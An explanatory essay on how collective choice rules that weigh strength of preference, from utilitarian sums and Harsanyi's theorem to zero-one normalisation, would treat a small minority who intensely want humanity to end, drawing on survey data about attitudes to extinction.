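# When a few people intensely want humanity to end: how rules that weigh strength of preference treat them

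## The question, the people who hold this wish, and one worked example

A collective choice rule turns many people's preferences into one decision. Majority voting, the most familiar example, counts each person once regardless of how strongly they feel, so the vote of someone who hardly cares about the outcome cancels out the vote of someone who cares about little else. If a reservoir would drown the homes of thirty families and save everyone else in the region a few coins a month, the reservoir would win a majority vote. Economists and philosophers have devised rules that also take into account how strongly each person feels. Some add up everyone's gains and losses, some use how much people would pay, and some give each person a budget of votes that they can concentrate on the issues they care about most.

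Rules that weigh strength of preference protect intense minorities, whether or not their cause is sympathetic. Suppose a very small group intensely wants humanity to end, while nearly everyone else wants it to continue. The group would lose a head count by an enormous margin. If strength of feeling counts, the margin alone doesn't decide the outcome, which also depends on how strong the wish is, how the rule measures strength, and whether members of the group can gain by exaggerating. This is mostly a test case for theories of collective choice, but it also matters in practice because researchers have proposed combining the preferences of all humanity to set the goal of a future superintelligent AI, and developers already train AI models on the judgments of many people.

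### Two ways for humanity to end

Ending humanity means causing there to be no more humans, either suddenly or gradually. In a sudden ending, something kills everyone. In a gradual ending, births stop and the people now alive live out their lives.

If humanity ended suddenly, the majority would lose their own lives and everything that would have come later. If it ended gradually, no one would die early (though growing old in a world without younger people would be hard), and the majority would mainly lose descendants and the projects that later generations would have continued. Some philosophers think this second loss is serious even apart from anyone's welfare. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, examines the idea that extinction would be regrettable because humanity still has work to complete. Some evidence suggests that ordinary people feel something similar. Coleman, Caviola and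 colleagues, in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, found that people prefer a long human history with fewer people alive at once, such as 1 million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter one with more.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) compared the two endings more directly. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that strikes 80% of the world's population, and one that strikes 100%. One group was told that the catastrophe killed its victims at once, and another that it left them unable to have children. This difference had little effect on the ranking. In the British sample, 83% of participants in each group put no catastrophe first and the total catastrophe last. In the American sample, 88% did so for killing and 92% for sterility.

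It made more difference to a follow-up question. The researchers asked those who had given this ranking which gap was larger, the one between no catastrophe and 80%, or the one between 80% and 100%. Only the second gap contains the loss of humanity's whole future. The share of British participants who thought the second gap larger rose from 23% when the catastrophe killed people to 47% when it sterilised them. The American share rose from 19% to 29%, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Schubert and colleagues take the British result to mean that deaths draw attention to the immediate victims, and that people think more about the lost future when nobody dies. So the majority has a real stake in preventing a gradual ending, though probably a smaller one than in not being killed.

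### Who wants humanity to end

People hold this wish for quite different reasons. Antinatalists think it wrong, or a harm, to bring new people into existence. David Benatar, the best known of them, holds that it would be better if there were no more people and indeed no more conscious life (quoted in Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*). Others give the prevention of suffering so much weight that no amount of happiness makes up for it, or judge on related grounds that continued existence is worse than extinction. The philosopher Knutsson starts from the view that extinction would be less bad, and cites the horrors that some humans suffer as one possible reason. Others focus on other species. Mogensen cites Paul Taylor's remark that the rest of the living world would probably greet human extinction with "Good riddance!", and Todd May's argument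 that the torment people inflict on animals gives some reason to think extinction desirable. Some people would hand the future to successor minds. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemic against the influence of utilitarians in AI companies, quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton as saying that human extinction would be acceptable if humans were really holding the universe back. Other people are malicious. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists revenge for past atrocities and the feeling of power over others among the motives that could drive a wish to kill everyone.

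Motive affects which ending a person would accept. An antinatalist can be content with a gradual ending and may find a sudden one abhorrent. Knutsson stresses that many acts that bear on extinction are ordinary and permissible, such as communicating, doing research or taking part in decisions about technology. Someone who wants AI systems to inherit the Earth would not accept an ending that leaves nothing behind. A malicious person may want extinction only for the killing. Motive also matters to anyone who would exclude malicious wishes from the count.

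### What surveys show about their number

In their first study, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad or not bad, and 143 of them (78%) answered "bad". The other 22% did not necessarily want extinction, since the question had no separate answer for people who were indifferent.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They report five studies with 2,147 participants in all, and three of the studies included a question with the answers "good", "bad" and "neither good nor bad". In the March 2024 study, they asked whether it would be "good or bad if humanity went extinct" in the next 100 years, defining extinction as "such that no human being will ever live anymore". The three samples answered as follows.

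| Sample | Participants | Good | Neither | Bad | Dropped beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, July 2022 | 185 | 6.5% | 24.9% | 68.6% | 13 of 198, failed attention check |
| China, February 2023 | 143 | 9.1% | 21.0% | 69.9% | 59 of 202, failed attention check |
| US, March 2024 | 251 | 6.8% | 27.1% | 66.1% | 7 of 258, did not finish |

These percentages represent 12, 13 and 17 people. With so few people, sampling error alone means the true value of the first could be anywhere from roughly 4% to 11%. The participants also came from commercial online panels, which are not random samples of either country.

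Calling an outcome good is also different from wanting it above all else. A person may think in a gloomy moment that the planet would be better off without humans, and still vote against extinction. The word "good" is itself ambiguous. When the philosopher Émile Torres circulated a survey through Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a reader objected to the item stating that a world without humanity would be good, because it could mean that such a world has positive value or only that it is better than a world with humans in it. Surveys can also undercount people who would welcome extinction. According to Coleman and colleagues, most participants pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone with a great deal of suffering, and they considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one. Someone who would welcome a peaceful, gradual ending might well have pictured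 the catastrophe and answered "bad".

Pollsters have mostly asked whether people fear or expect human extinction, rather than whether they want it. Quinnipiac University's poll of 30 September 2026, published as *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, found 73% of Americans concerned that AI could threaten human survival. YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 British adults how long humanity would last and what might end it, and 9% thought an extinction event likely in their lifetime. Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023 about the risk of extinction within 10 and 50 years. These answers don't show how many people want extinction, because someone can expect it without wanting it or want it without expecting it. The label "antinatalist" can also mislead. *The Causes and Role of Antinatalism in Poland* puts the share of antinatalists among 1,240 respondents at 38%, but it counts everyone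 who has no children and wants none, and most such people presumably don't object to other people having children.

Estimates for particular professions are even less reliable. AI Frontiers reports the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch's guesses that about 5% of AI professionals would accept extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and that about 10% are comfortable with it because AI will be morally superior. His figures don't come from a survey. If they were roughly right, the share of people who accept extinction would vary considerably with whose preferences a rule collects.

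### Why shares near 1% mean little

A small percentage in an opinion survey can come entirely from people who did not mean their answer. Someone who clicks at random on a question with three answers will pick "good" one time in three, so if 3 participants in 100 click at random, 1% of the sample will seem to welcome extinction even though nobody does. Jokers distort the result more because they all pick the same outrageous answer, so one joker in 100 is enough to produce that 1%.

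Attention checks, which are questions with an obviously correct answer, catch some of these people. The number caught is worrying, because careless respondents who happened to pass stayed in the sample. In Coleman and colleagues' Chinese sample, 59 people failed the check, more than four times as many as the 13 who passed it and answered "good". In their 2022 American sample, 13 people failed, and 12 passed and answered "good". YouGov's poll shows how easily small shares arise. When asked to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 2% of respondents included an alien invasion, though some of them surely meant it.

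Random clicking probably does not explain the whole result. For it to produce the 6.8% of March 2024 on its own, about a fifth of the remaining participants would have had to click at random, which seems too many. So some people do sincerely call extinction good, and others may hide the same opinion, since Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that stated beliefs may differ from true ones. But a sample of 251 is too small to show whether one person in a thousand wants extinction more than any alternative, because at that rate the expected number of such people in the sample is only about 0.25.

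None of these surveys measures how strongly the minority feels. In the March 2024 study, participants also rated how bad extinction would be, from 1 for "not bad at all" to 7 for "extremely bad". The average was 5.56, and 74% chose a number above the midpoint. The scale has no "good" end, so someone who longs for extinction and someone who is indifferent to it would both choose 1. The scale in Schubert and colleagues' first study ran from "definitely not bad" to "definitely bad", which measures certainty at least as much as strength of feeling.

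There is slightly more evidence about the majority. The American participants of March 2024 ranked eight social issues by importance. On average, they placed reducing the risk of extinction sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes. This is weak evidence that their feelings about extinction are mild, since someone who dreads it may still rank it low if they think it is unlikely or hard to prevent.

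### Order and strength

A rule that weighs strength of preference needs more information than a ranking. Ordinal utility uses numbers to record only the order in which a person prefers the options. If someone likes E best, then C, then D, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 express this, and so do 1,000, 2 and 1. Cardinal utility also uses the sizes of the gaps between the numbers to record how much more the person wants one option than another.

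Asking people to name such numbers outright tends to produce guesses. The standard alternative, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, is to find out what gambles they would take. Let E be the ending of humanity, C a fairly good future in which humanity continues, and D a continuing future with far more suffering in it. Take a person who ranks them E, C, D. Assign her favourite, E, a utility of 1 and her least favourite, D, a utility of 0. Then offer her a choice between C for certain and a lottery that yields E with probability *p* and D with probability 1 − *p*. If *p* is close to 1 she takes the lottery, and if it is close to 0 she takes C. Somewhere in between lies a value at which she does not mind which she gets, and at that value C must be worth as much to her as the lottery:

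*u*(C) = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Two people with the same ranking, and so the same ordinal utilities, can give very different answers. One is indifferent at *p* = 0.9, so she would give up C only for at least a 90% chance of E, which means C is almost as good as E to her. Another is indifferent at *p* = 0.02, so she would accept a 98% risk of the miserable future D for a 2% chance of E. Only the second fits the description of someone who intensely wants humanity to end.

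People face lotteries like this in real life. Knutsson mentions technologies that could greatly reduce illness or suffering but carry some risk of human extinction. Deciding whether to adopt one at a given level of risk means answering a lottery question. Members of the majority rank E lowest, so their question is how large a chance of E they would accept to get C instead of D.

Some of them will say they would accept no chance of E, however small. The method then fails, because no value of *p* short of certainty makes them indifferent, and no finite number describes how bad E is for them. It also fails for a person who gives suffering such overriding weight that they prefer any chance of E, however tiny, to the certainty of a future that contains suffering. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory excludes such preferences through an assumption called continuity. The assumption is substantial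 here because the people it leaves out are plausibly among those who feel most strongly on either side.

It is also unclear how stable people's answers are. Schubert and colleagues asked for cardinal information when they asked which of two gaps was larger, and the answers changed with the description. The share of British participants who thought the last step to extinction was the larger gap rose from 23% to 50% after a reminder to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when the surviving future was a utopia. The effect of the utopia is reasonable enough, since losing a better future is a bigger loss. The effect of the reminder is more troubling, because it told participants little they could not have worked out for themselves.

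Even perfect answers to lottery questions would not show whether one person's preference is stronger than another's. The 0 and the 1 on each person's scale are conventions, like the zero and the degree on a thermometer, and multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten changes none of the lotteries she would accept. The method can compare the sizes of two gaps in utility for the same person. Comparing one person's gap with someone else's requires a separate judgment, called an interpersonal comparison.

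### The standing example

In this example, a community of 1,000,000 people must choose between E and several futures in which humanity continues. A minority of 1,000 people rank E first. The majority, the other 999,000, rank E last and like C best among the futures in which humanity continues. There are therefore 999 people in the majority for each person in the minority.

A person's stake is the gap in cardinal utility between E and C. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that everyone within a group has the same stake, and choose the unit so that each majority member's stake against E is 1. Each minority member's stake in favour of E is then *r*, the intensity ratio:

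*r* = (a minority member's stake in E) ÷ (a majority member's stake against E)

At *r* = 1 the two groups feel equally strongly, and at *r* = 50 one member of the minority has as much at stake as fifty members of the majority. A rule's break-even point is the value of *r*, or of another quantity such as money or votes, at which the rule's outcome switches from continuing humanity to ending it.

The share of one in a thousand is an assumption, not an estimate. It is far below the 6.5% to 9.1% who answered "good" in Coleman and colleagues' three samples, because presumably few of those people want extinction above everything else. If all of them did, the example would change considerably, since only about eight to eleven people in those samples answered "bad" for each person who answered "good".

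No survey measures *r* either. Its value depends on both groups' preferences, so it varies with the kind of ending. In a sudden ending, majority members would lose their own lives, so they have more at stake than in a gradual one, where they would lose only descendants and unfinished projects. If the minority wants both endings equally, *r* is therefore lower for the sudden ending.

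## Adding up how strongly people feel

The most direct way to take strength of feeling into account is to add it up. Under the utilitarian rule, a community sums everyone's cardinal utilities for each option and chooses the option with the largest total. This requires comparing utilities between people. Whether people can do that is a hard question, but if we assume they can, the arithmetic is easy.

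Moving from C to E gives each minority member *r* units and costs each majority member 1 unit, so E wins if

1,000 × *r* > 999,000, which means *r* > 999

The break-even point is simply the number of opponents for each supporter. If a share *p* of the population wants E and everyone else opposes it equally strongly, then

break-even *r* = (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

| Minority's share | Break-even *r* |
|---|---|
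| 8 people in 8 billion | 999,999,999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 1 in 10 | 9 |

Only the group's total matters, so its members need not feel equally strongly. If 999 of the 1,000 had a stake of 1 each, the last member could still bring about E with a stake of just over 998,001.

E also has to beat every other future, and it may lose to a compromise. Suppose *r* is 1,500, which puts E ahead of C by 501,000 units. Now suppose humanity could instead continue in much smaller numbers. If each majority member loses 0.1 units under this future and each minority member gains half of what they would from E, it is 650,100 units ahead of C and beats E. Whether such a compromise exists depends on the minority's motive. An antinatalist may well think that fewer births are better than many, but a malicious person would gain nothing from a smaller humanity.

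Under a raw sum, the minority can also make the community less cautious when *r* is well below 999 and the minority does not get its way. For example, a technology might make life better by 0.01 for each majority member if it works, make no difference to the minority, and carry some risk of ending humanity. If the minority did not care about E, the community would accept a risk of up to about 1%. At *r* = 500 it would accept about 2%, and at *r* = 900 about 9%, because the minority's gain from E would cancel most of the majority's loss.

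### Harsanyi's theorem

It isn't obvious why a community should add utilities rather than combine them in some other way. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. In its usual modern form, his aggregation theorem has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk.
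- The community's ranking of lotteries satisfies the same axioms.
- If everyone considers one lottery at least as good as another, so does the community. If someone also considers it strictly better, the community does too. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle.

It follows that the community must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ, with every weight positive

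Harsanyi's original third premise was weaker and required only that the community be indifferent whenever all its members are. That version also allows negative weights, so a community could count the minority's wish as a reason against E.

In *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) give a proof that uses little more than coin tosses. Ann and Bob each receive a piece of fruit. On each person's own scale, their favourite fruit scores 1 and their least favourite scores 0. On the community's scale, the outcome scores 1 if both get their favourite and 0 if both get their least favourite. An apple scores *a* on Ann's scale, and a strawberry scores *s* on Bob's.

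Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, while tails gives each of them their least favourite fruit. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob his least favourite, while tails gives Ann her least favourite and Bob the strawberry. Either way, Ann has a 50% chance of the apple and Bob a 50% chance of the strawberry, so both are indifferent between the tosses. By the Pareto premise, the community must be indifferent too. The apple and the strawberry together must therefore score exactly as much as the apple alone plus the strawberry alone.

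It remains to score each gift alone. Let *w* be the community's score when Ann gets her favourite and Bob his least favourite. Ann values the apple like a lottery that gives her favourite with probability *a*, and Bob's fruit stays the same, so the apple alone scores *a* × *w*. By the same reasoning, the strawberry alone scores *s* × *v*, where *v* is the community's score when Bob gets his favourite and Ann her least favourite. Together:

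community's score = *w* × *a* + *v* × *s*

The premises barely constrain *w* and *v*. Both must be positive, and on these scales they add up to 1, but weights of 0.999 and 0.001 satisfy the premises just as well as 0.5 and 0.5. The theorem therefore does not determine *r*. Because the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, the weights alone determine how large one person's stake is relative to another's. A community can satisfy all three premises with weights that make *r* equal to 2, so that humanity continues, or with weights that make it 2,000, so that humanity ends.

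The extinction example fits the theorem poorly in other ways too. In the proof, each person receives fruit separately, but humanity can't end for one person and continue for their neighbour. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that mathematicians have proved the theorem without separate outcomes, though the weights may then not be unique. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed population, but E changes who will ever exist. The theorem therefore applies here only if the sum is limited to people already alive.

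The Pareto premise seems harder to defend when people disagree about facts. Suppose the majority supports a new technology because they expect it to cure disease, and the minority supports it because they expect it to kill everyone. Everybody wants the technology, but at least one group is badly mistaken, so their agreement is a poor reason to build it. Greaves cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont for the general objection that people are sovereign over their tastes, but their factual beliefs do not deserve the same deference. Harsanyi's theorem avoids this problem because it assumes that everyone ranks lotteries with the same known odds.

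### Does the theorem prove utilitarianism?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark disputed Harsanyi's claim to have justified utilitarianism. The utilities in his theorem are numbers that represent rankings of lotteries, whereas utilitarians want to add up well-being. The theorem does not guarantee that equal increases in these numbers represent equal increases in well-being. Weymark (2005) argues in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is fundamentally ordinal, while Harsanyi's conclusion needs cardinal utility.

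Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap with a case in which utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 units and another with none have about 3.2, even though total well-being is the same. Ranking outcomes by this total utility is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, and it satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises.

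The objection applies to anyone who measures the minority's feelings with lotteries. The person whose lottery answer put C only 2% of the way from the miserable future D up to E may just like taking risks. If her utilities are the squares of her well-being, C is about 14% of the way up in well-being, and her answer makes C look worse for her than it is.

Harsanyi replied that if everyone agrees that society should maximise the sum of these numbers, refusing to call them welfare is a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves, who quotes the exchange, defends him on different grounds. She tentatively argues that before decision theory, the word "well-being" was not precise enough to settle whether one gap was twice as large as another. If she is right, the word did not refer to an independent quantity that Harsanyi could have overlooked. Others have tried to repair the argument. Mongin (1994)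 restated the theorem in a different formal framework and argued that this meets at least one of Sen's main objections, and Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) added assumptions to the theorem to give its conclusion a utilitarian reading.

Greaves's defence applies only to differences on one person's scale. She concedes that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This principle makes sense only if one person's well-being can equal another's, so it assumes that well-being can be compared between people.

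### Can anyone compare strengths of feeling?

The economist Lionel Robbins gave the classic argument that no one can compare how strongly different people feel. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) attacked the popular claim that moving money from rich to poor must increase total satisfaction because an extra pound means less to someone who already has many. He accepted that each extra pound means less to the same person, but denied that this allows anyone to compare what a pound means to a rich person with what it means to a poor person.

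Robbins wrote that if two observers disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, they can ask A or watch what A chooses. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking won't settle it, because A and B may each claim to have more. A blood test wouldn't settle it either, because it doesn't measure satisfaction. He imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior caste. His hosts might find this hateful, but they couldn't show that he was wrong. The minority who want humanity to end need to make the same claim about themselves, with a thousand in place of ten.

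Robbins did not want to ban such comparisons. He thought it convenient to assume that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, and even thought that modern societies built on any other assumption would be unstable. But he held that the assumption is a value judgment, so anyone who adopts it should defend it as one. Someone who applied the assumption here might rescale everyone's utilities to the same range before adding them, which is a different rule with a different break-even point.

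List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, agrees with Robbins that many incompatible assignments of utility fit everything people do, but disagrees about what follows. For example, multiplying all the minority's utilities by 1,000 raises *r* from 2 to 2,000 without changing any of their predicted choices. List compares this to the philosopher W. V. Quine's thesis that rival translations of a language can fit all the observable behaviour of its speakers. People still translate, because they share conventions that favour one translation over the others. According to List, people can similarly compare utilities if they give moral significance to certain states or adopt a fixed link between utility and something observable.

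A community can't avoid the issue by declining to compare how strongly people feel. Harsanyi pointed out in 1955 that someone whose choices satisfy his premises must act as if they had compared people's utilities, whatever they think of the evidence for such comparisons. A community that counts everyone equally and chooses C over E acts as if *r* were below 999.

Harsanyi also explained how people make these comparisons. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, begins with someone who has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wonders which of his friends would enjoy it most. To answer, he has to imagine being each friend, with that friend's tastes as well as that friend's seat. Harsanyi expressed this idea as a function:

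*U*ᵢ = *V*(person *i*'s position, person *i*'s traits)

The position covers a person's economic and other resources. The traits cover whatever in their inherited makeup, upbringing and experience explains why their tastes differ from other people's. Because the traits account for all these differences, the same function *V* describes everyone. A utilitarian needs *V* only to compare gains and losses, not to tell who is better off overall. Nobody knows *V* well, and people will misjudge others, especially those from very different backgrounds, but Harsanyi replied to Robbins that such mistakes don't make the judgments meaningless.

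He used a similar exercise in his other main argument for adding utilities, the impartial observer theorem. In it, an observer has an equal chance of becoming any of the million people, with that person's tastes. Her chance of joining the minority is 1 in 1,000, so she chooses E if 0.001 × *r* > 0.999 × 1, which again means *r* > 999. But she must first compare getting E with the minority's tastes to suffering it with the majority's, and two equally careful observers could reach different answers.

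Harsanyi admitted that imagination sometimes fails. He described people who claim to get great pleasure from a very esoteric form of abstract art that leaves him cold, despite his best efforts to understand it. He might never know whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. For most people, a longing for human extinction is much more like the abstract art than like the concert. Harsanyi took comfort that very few political decisions depend on such cases, but the choice between E and C depends on one.

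### Settling for a rough comparison

Perhaps no one needs an exact value of *r*. *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1970) develops a position between full comparability and none. The usual illustration is the emperor Nero enjoying himself while Rome burns. No one can say exactly how his pleasure compared with an average citizen's loss. But in a city of perhaps a million people, total welfare fell unless his pleasure was about a million times as great, and most people can reject that possibility without a theory of mind.

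A partial comparison gives a range of possible values for *r*, and one option beats another only if its total is higher throughout the range. In the standing example, showing that *r* is below 999 is enough to rank C above E. So C beats E if *r* lies somewhere between 0.1 and 50, but if it lies between 10 and 5,000, the rule can't rank them.

When the majority's own lives are at stake, a thought experiment can supply such a bound. List suggests choosing a state to treat as equivalent across people. We can assume that dying early while humanity carries on is about as bad for a minority member as for anyone else. If humanity ended suddenly, each majority member would lose at least that much, so a minority member's own early death is a loss of at most 1 unit for her.

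Now offer her a gamble. With probability *s* humanity ends, and otherwise she alone dies. If she turns it down, she keeps C. Turning it down shows that the possible gain, *s* × *r*, is worth less to her than the possible loss, which is at most (1 − *s*) × 1. So

*r* < (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*

This is the break-even formula with *s* in place of *p*. So *r* is below the break-even point if she refuses the gamble when her chance of E equals the minority's share of the population. In the standing example, she would have to refuse to accept near-certain death in exchange for a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity ends.

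I would be surprised, as would most observers, if many people accepted.

Most people who tell a survey that extinction would be good would presumably refuse the gamble. People have accepted certain death for a cause, but they usually believed their death would achieve something. There would still be a bound even if the assumption about early death were off by a fairly large amount. If a minority member valued her own life ten times as much as a majority member does, refusing the gamble at a 1% chance of E would put *r* below 990.

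But the bound doesn't cover everyone. Someone in despair, who puts little value on her own life, might accept the gamble without feeling especially strongly about E. Someone who gives suffering overriding weight might accept it at any odds, and for that person *r* has no finite value. The test also depends on what people would actually do. If the community relied on what they said they would do, members of the minority could gain by exaggerating.

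A gradual ending weakens the bound much more. Suppose that losing descendants and unfinished projects is one-fiftieth as bad for a majority member as dying early. A minority of one in a thousand then wins if each of its members values E about 20 times as much as her own life, so the relevant gamble offers roughly a 5% chance of E. A devoted activist might conceivably take that. If the minority is eight people among eight billion, the chance falls to about one in 20 million, which hardly anyone would take. Ordinary evidence therefore protects the majority well against a sudden ending or a tiny minority, but rather poorly against a gradual ending that one person in a thousand wants.

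### The utility monster

If the evidence had instead shown that *r* was above 999, the minority of 1,000 people would in effect be what Robert Nozick called a utility monster in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A utility monster gains enormously more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. An apple might give an ordinary person one unit of pleasure and the monster a hundred. Anyone who maximises total utility would have to give the monster all the apples and, if it gained enough from eating people, let it eat them. Nozick took this as an objection to utilitarianism.

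Derek Parfit replied that no one can really imagine a being with a million times the utility of a very well-off person, so intuitions about utility monsters are poor evidence. His reply helps against eight people in eight billion, whose preferences would have to be even more extreme than that to outweigh everyone else's. It helps less against a minority of 1 in 100, whose preferences would only have to be just over 99 times as strong as other people's. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have also suggested that digital minds could one day get far more well-being out of resources than humans do, so utility monsters might come to exist.

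Utilitarians can also accept the result. If *r* is 2,000, keeping humanity going satisfies preferences worth 999,000 units and frustrates preferences worth 2 million. On this view, E seems monstrous mainly because people don't believe the number, and an impartial observer who did believe it would choose E. Critics can accept the arithmetic and still object that the observer gambles with her own prospects, while the majority would lose their lives for a benefit that goes to other people. John Rawls made this objection to utilitarianism in general, arguing that it does not take the distinction between persons seriously.

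Replacing the sum with another rule may only change which people become monsters. Under maximin, a community chooses the option whose worst-off member is best off, so an unhappy being has a claim on others that an already happy one lacks. Suppose that C leaves each majority member at a welfare level of 10 and each minority member, who finds humanity's continued existence unbearable, at 1. If E leaves everyone at 2, maximin selects E, even if the minority is a single person. Prioritarianism lies between maximin and the sum, since it gives the minority extra weight if its members are badly off but still takes into account how many people are affected.

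### Wanting an outcome and benefiting from it

So far *r* has measured how strongly people want E, which may differ greatly from how much they would benefit from it. Greaves notes that Harsanyi and most of his commentators add up preferences. This is the same as adding up what is good for people only if getting what they prefer always makes them better off.

If humanity ended suddenly, members of the minority would die along with everyone else and would never experience the satisfaction of getting their way. If well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering, most of them would lose about as much as someone in the majority. The total then falls by roughly 1,000,000, and there is no break-even point, because E is worse for nearly everyone, including most of those who want it. The exceptions are people whose remaining lives would contain more suffering than happiness, and helping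 them does not require anyone else to die.

A person who wants humanity to end may not want it for her own sake. An antinatalist typically wants births to stop for the sake of those who would otherwise be born. A utilitarian who counts both her preference and the suffering she wants to prevent counts the same consideration twice. Harsanyi would have left out preferences that spring from malice, but that would not exclude hers.

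List reports the philosopher Daniel Hausman's argument that comparisons between people are possible only if utility means the satisfaction of preferences, and that utility in this sense is not the morally relevant quantity that utilitarians need. Yew-Kwang Ng is more optimistic about comparing welfare itself. His *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* relies on the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive, which could serve as a common unit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that on this measure a more sensitive person gains more from the same improvement.

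If humanity ended gradually, counting welfare in perceptible steps would limit the stakes on both sides. A minority member might feel relief for the rest of her life, but her happiness could rise by only so many steps. Much of the majority's loss would come after their own deaths, when they could no longer feel it. If they hardly noticed the loss during their lives, even a modest gain for each minority member could make the ratio of individual gain to individual loss large.

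A utilitarian who counts the welfare of future people would get a very different total. Suppose humanity would otherwise continue for another 100 generations of a million people, and each person's life would be worth 1 unit. The loss from E would grow from 999,000 to 100,999,000 units, and the break-even point would rise to 100,999. An antinatalist would count those same lives as losses, and at −1 each, E would win even if no one alive wanted it.

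## Putting everyone on the same scale before adding

If nobody can establish how large *r* is, a community can decide to count everyone's preferences equally. It rescales each person's utilities by a common rule, called a normalisation, and then adds them up. The choice of rule matters because two people's preferences can be equally large by one measure and very unequal by another.

### From worst to best

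The simplest rule is range normalisation, also called the zero-one rule. Each person's worst option scores 0, their best scores 1, and everything else keeps its relative position in between:

normalised utility = (utility of the option − utility of the worst) ÷ (utility of the best − utility of the worst)

Suppose E and C are the only options. Each minority member scores E at 1 and C at 0, and each majority member does the reverse, so C wins by 999,000 points to 1,000. Multiplying the minority's utilities by a billion makes no difference, because the division cancels the factor. With two options the rule is a majority vote, and *r* has no break-even point.

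With more options, strength of preference matters again, but only relative to a person's other preferences. The person who would accept a 98% risk of the miserable future D for a 2% chance of E scores C at 0.02, so her stake in E over C is 0.98. If all 1,000 minority members were like her, E would still lose by 999,000 to 980. No one's stake can exceed 1, so a minority this small can win only if the majority's average stake is below 1/999.

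Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, gave the best-known justification for adding utilities on this scale. They started from the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of turning individual rankings into a collective one satisfies a few mild-looking conditions. One of these, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the community's ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Their main change was to drop the part of this condition that forbids a community to consider strength of preference. They proved that only relative utilitarianism, their name for summing zero-one utilities, satisfies the weakened conditions.

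An example adapted from *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) shows why Arrow's condition seems too strict. One person scores E at 1 and C at 0, another does the opposite, and both score a much smaller humanity at α. Arrow's condition requires the community to rank the three options the same way for every α between 0 and 1, even though the smaller humanity is a nearly perfect compromise when α is 0.99 and nearly the worst outcome for both people when α is 0.01.

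Dhillon and Mertens kept a weaker condition about redundant options. An option is redundant if everyone considers it exactly as good as some lottery over the other options. If people change their minds about which lottery that is, the community's ranking of the other options must stay the same.

*Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) gives a simpler proof from similar axioms, which makes it easier to see how each axiom affects an unusual minority. It starts with Harsanyi's weighted sum, in which a person's weight may depend on everybody's preferences. A community could give people extra weight because they differ so much from everyone else, or almost none because it finds their preferences in bad taste. A separability axiom rules out the extra weight by requiring the trade-off between two people to depend only on those two people's preferences. The redundancy condition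 then rules out the reduced weight by making each person's weight the same whatever they prefer. Finally, an anonymity axiom makes the weights equal, so people who want humanity to end count neither more nor less than anyone else. The proof needs more than six times as many options as people, or over six million in the standing example.

Two people with equal scores on this scale may still differ in how strongly they feel, as Rossi (2006) notes in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, treat the scale as a normative judgment, like Robbins's assumption that people have equal capacities for satisfaction. They measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another by how much probability of their best outcome, rather than their worst, the person would give up to get it. Nobody can give up more than 100 percentage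 points, so no one's stake can exceed 1.

### What the zero-one scale compares

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defended the scale on different grounds, arguing that it is the only correct way to compare how well people's preferences are satisfied, whether or not anyone considers it fair. A person's preferences are satisfied completely if her best outcome comes about and not at all if her worst does, and nobody else's can be satisfied less than that. Someone who claims that E would satisfy a minority member more than C would satisfy a majority member must be measuring something else, such as pleasure or longing.

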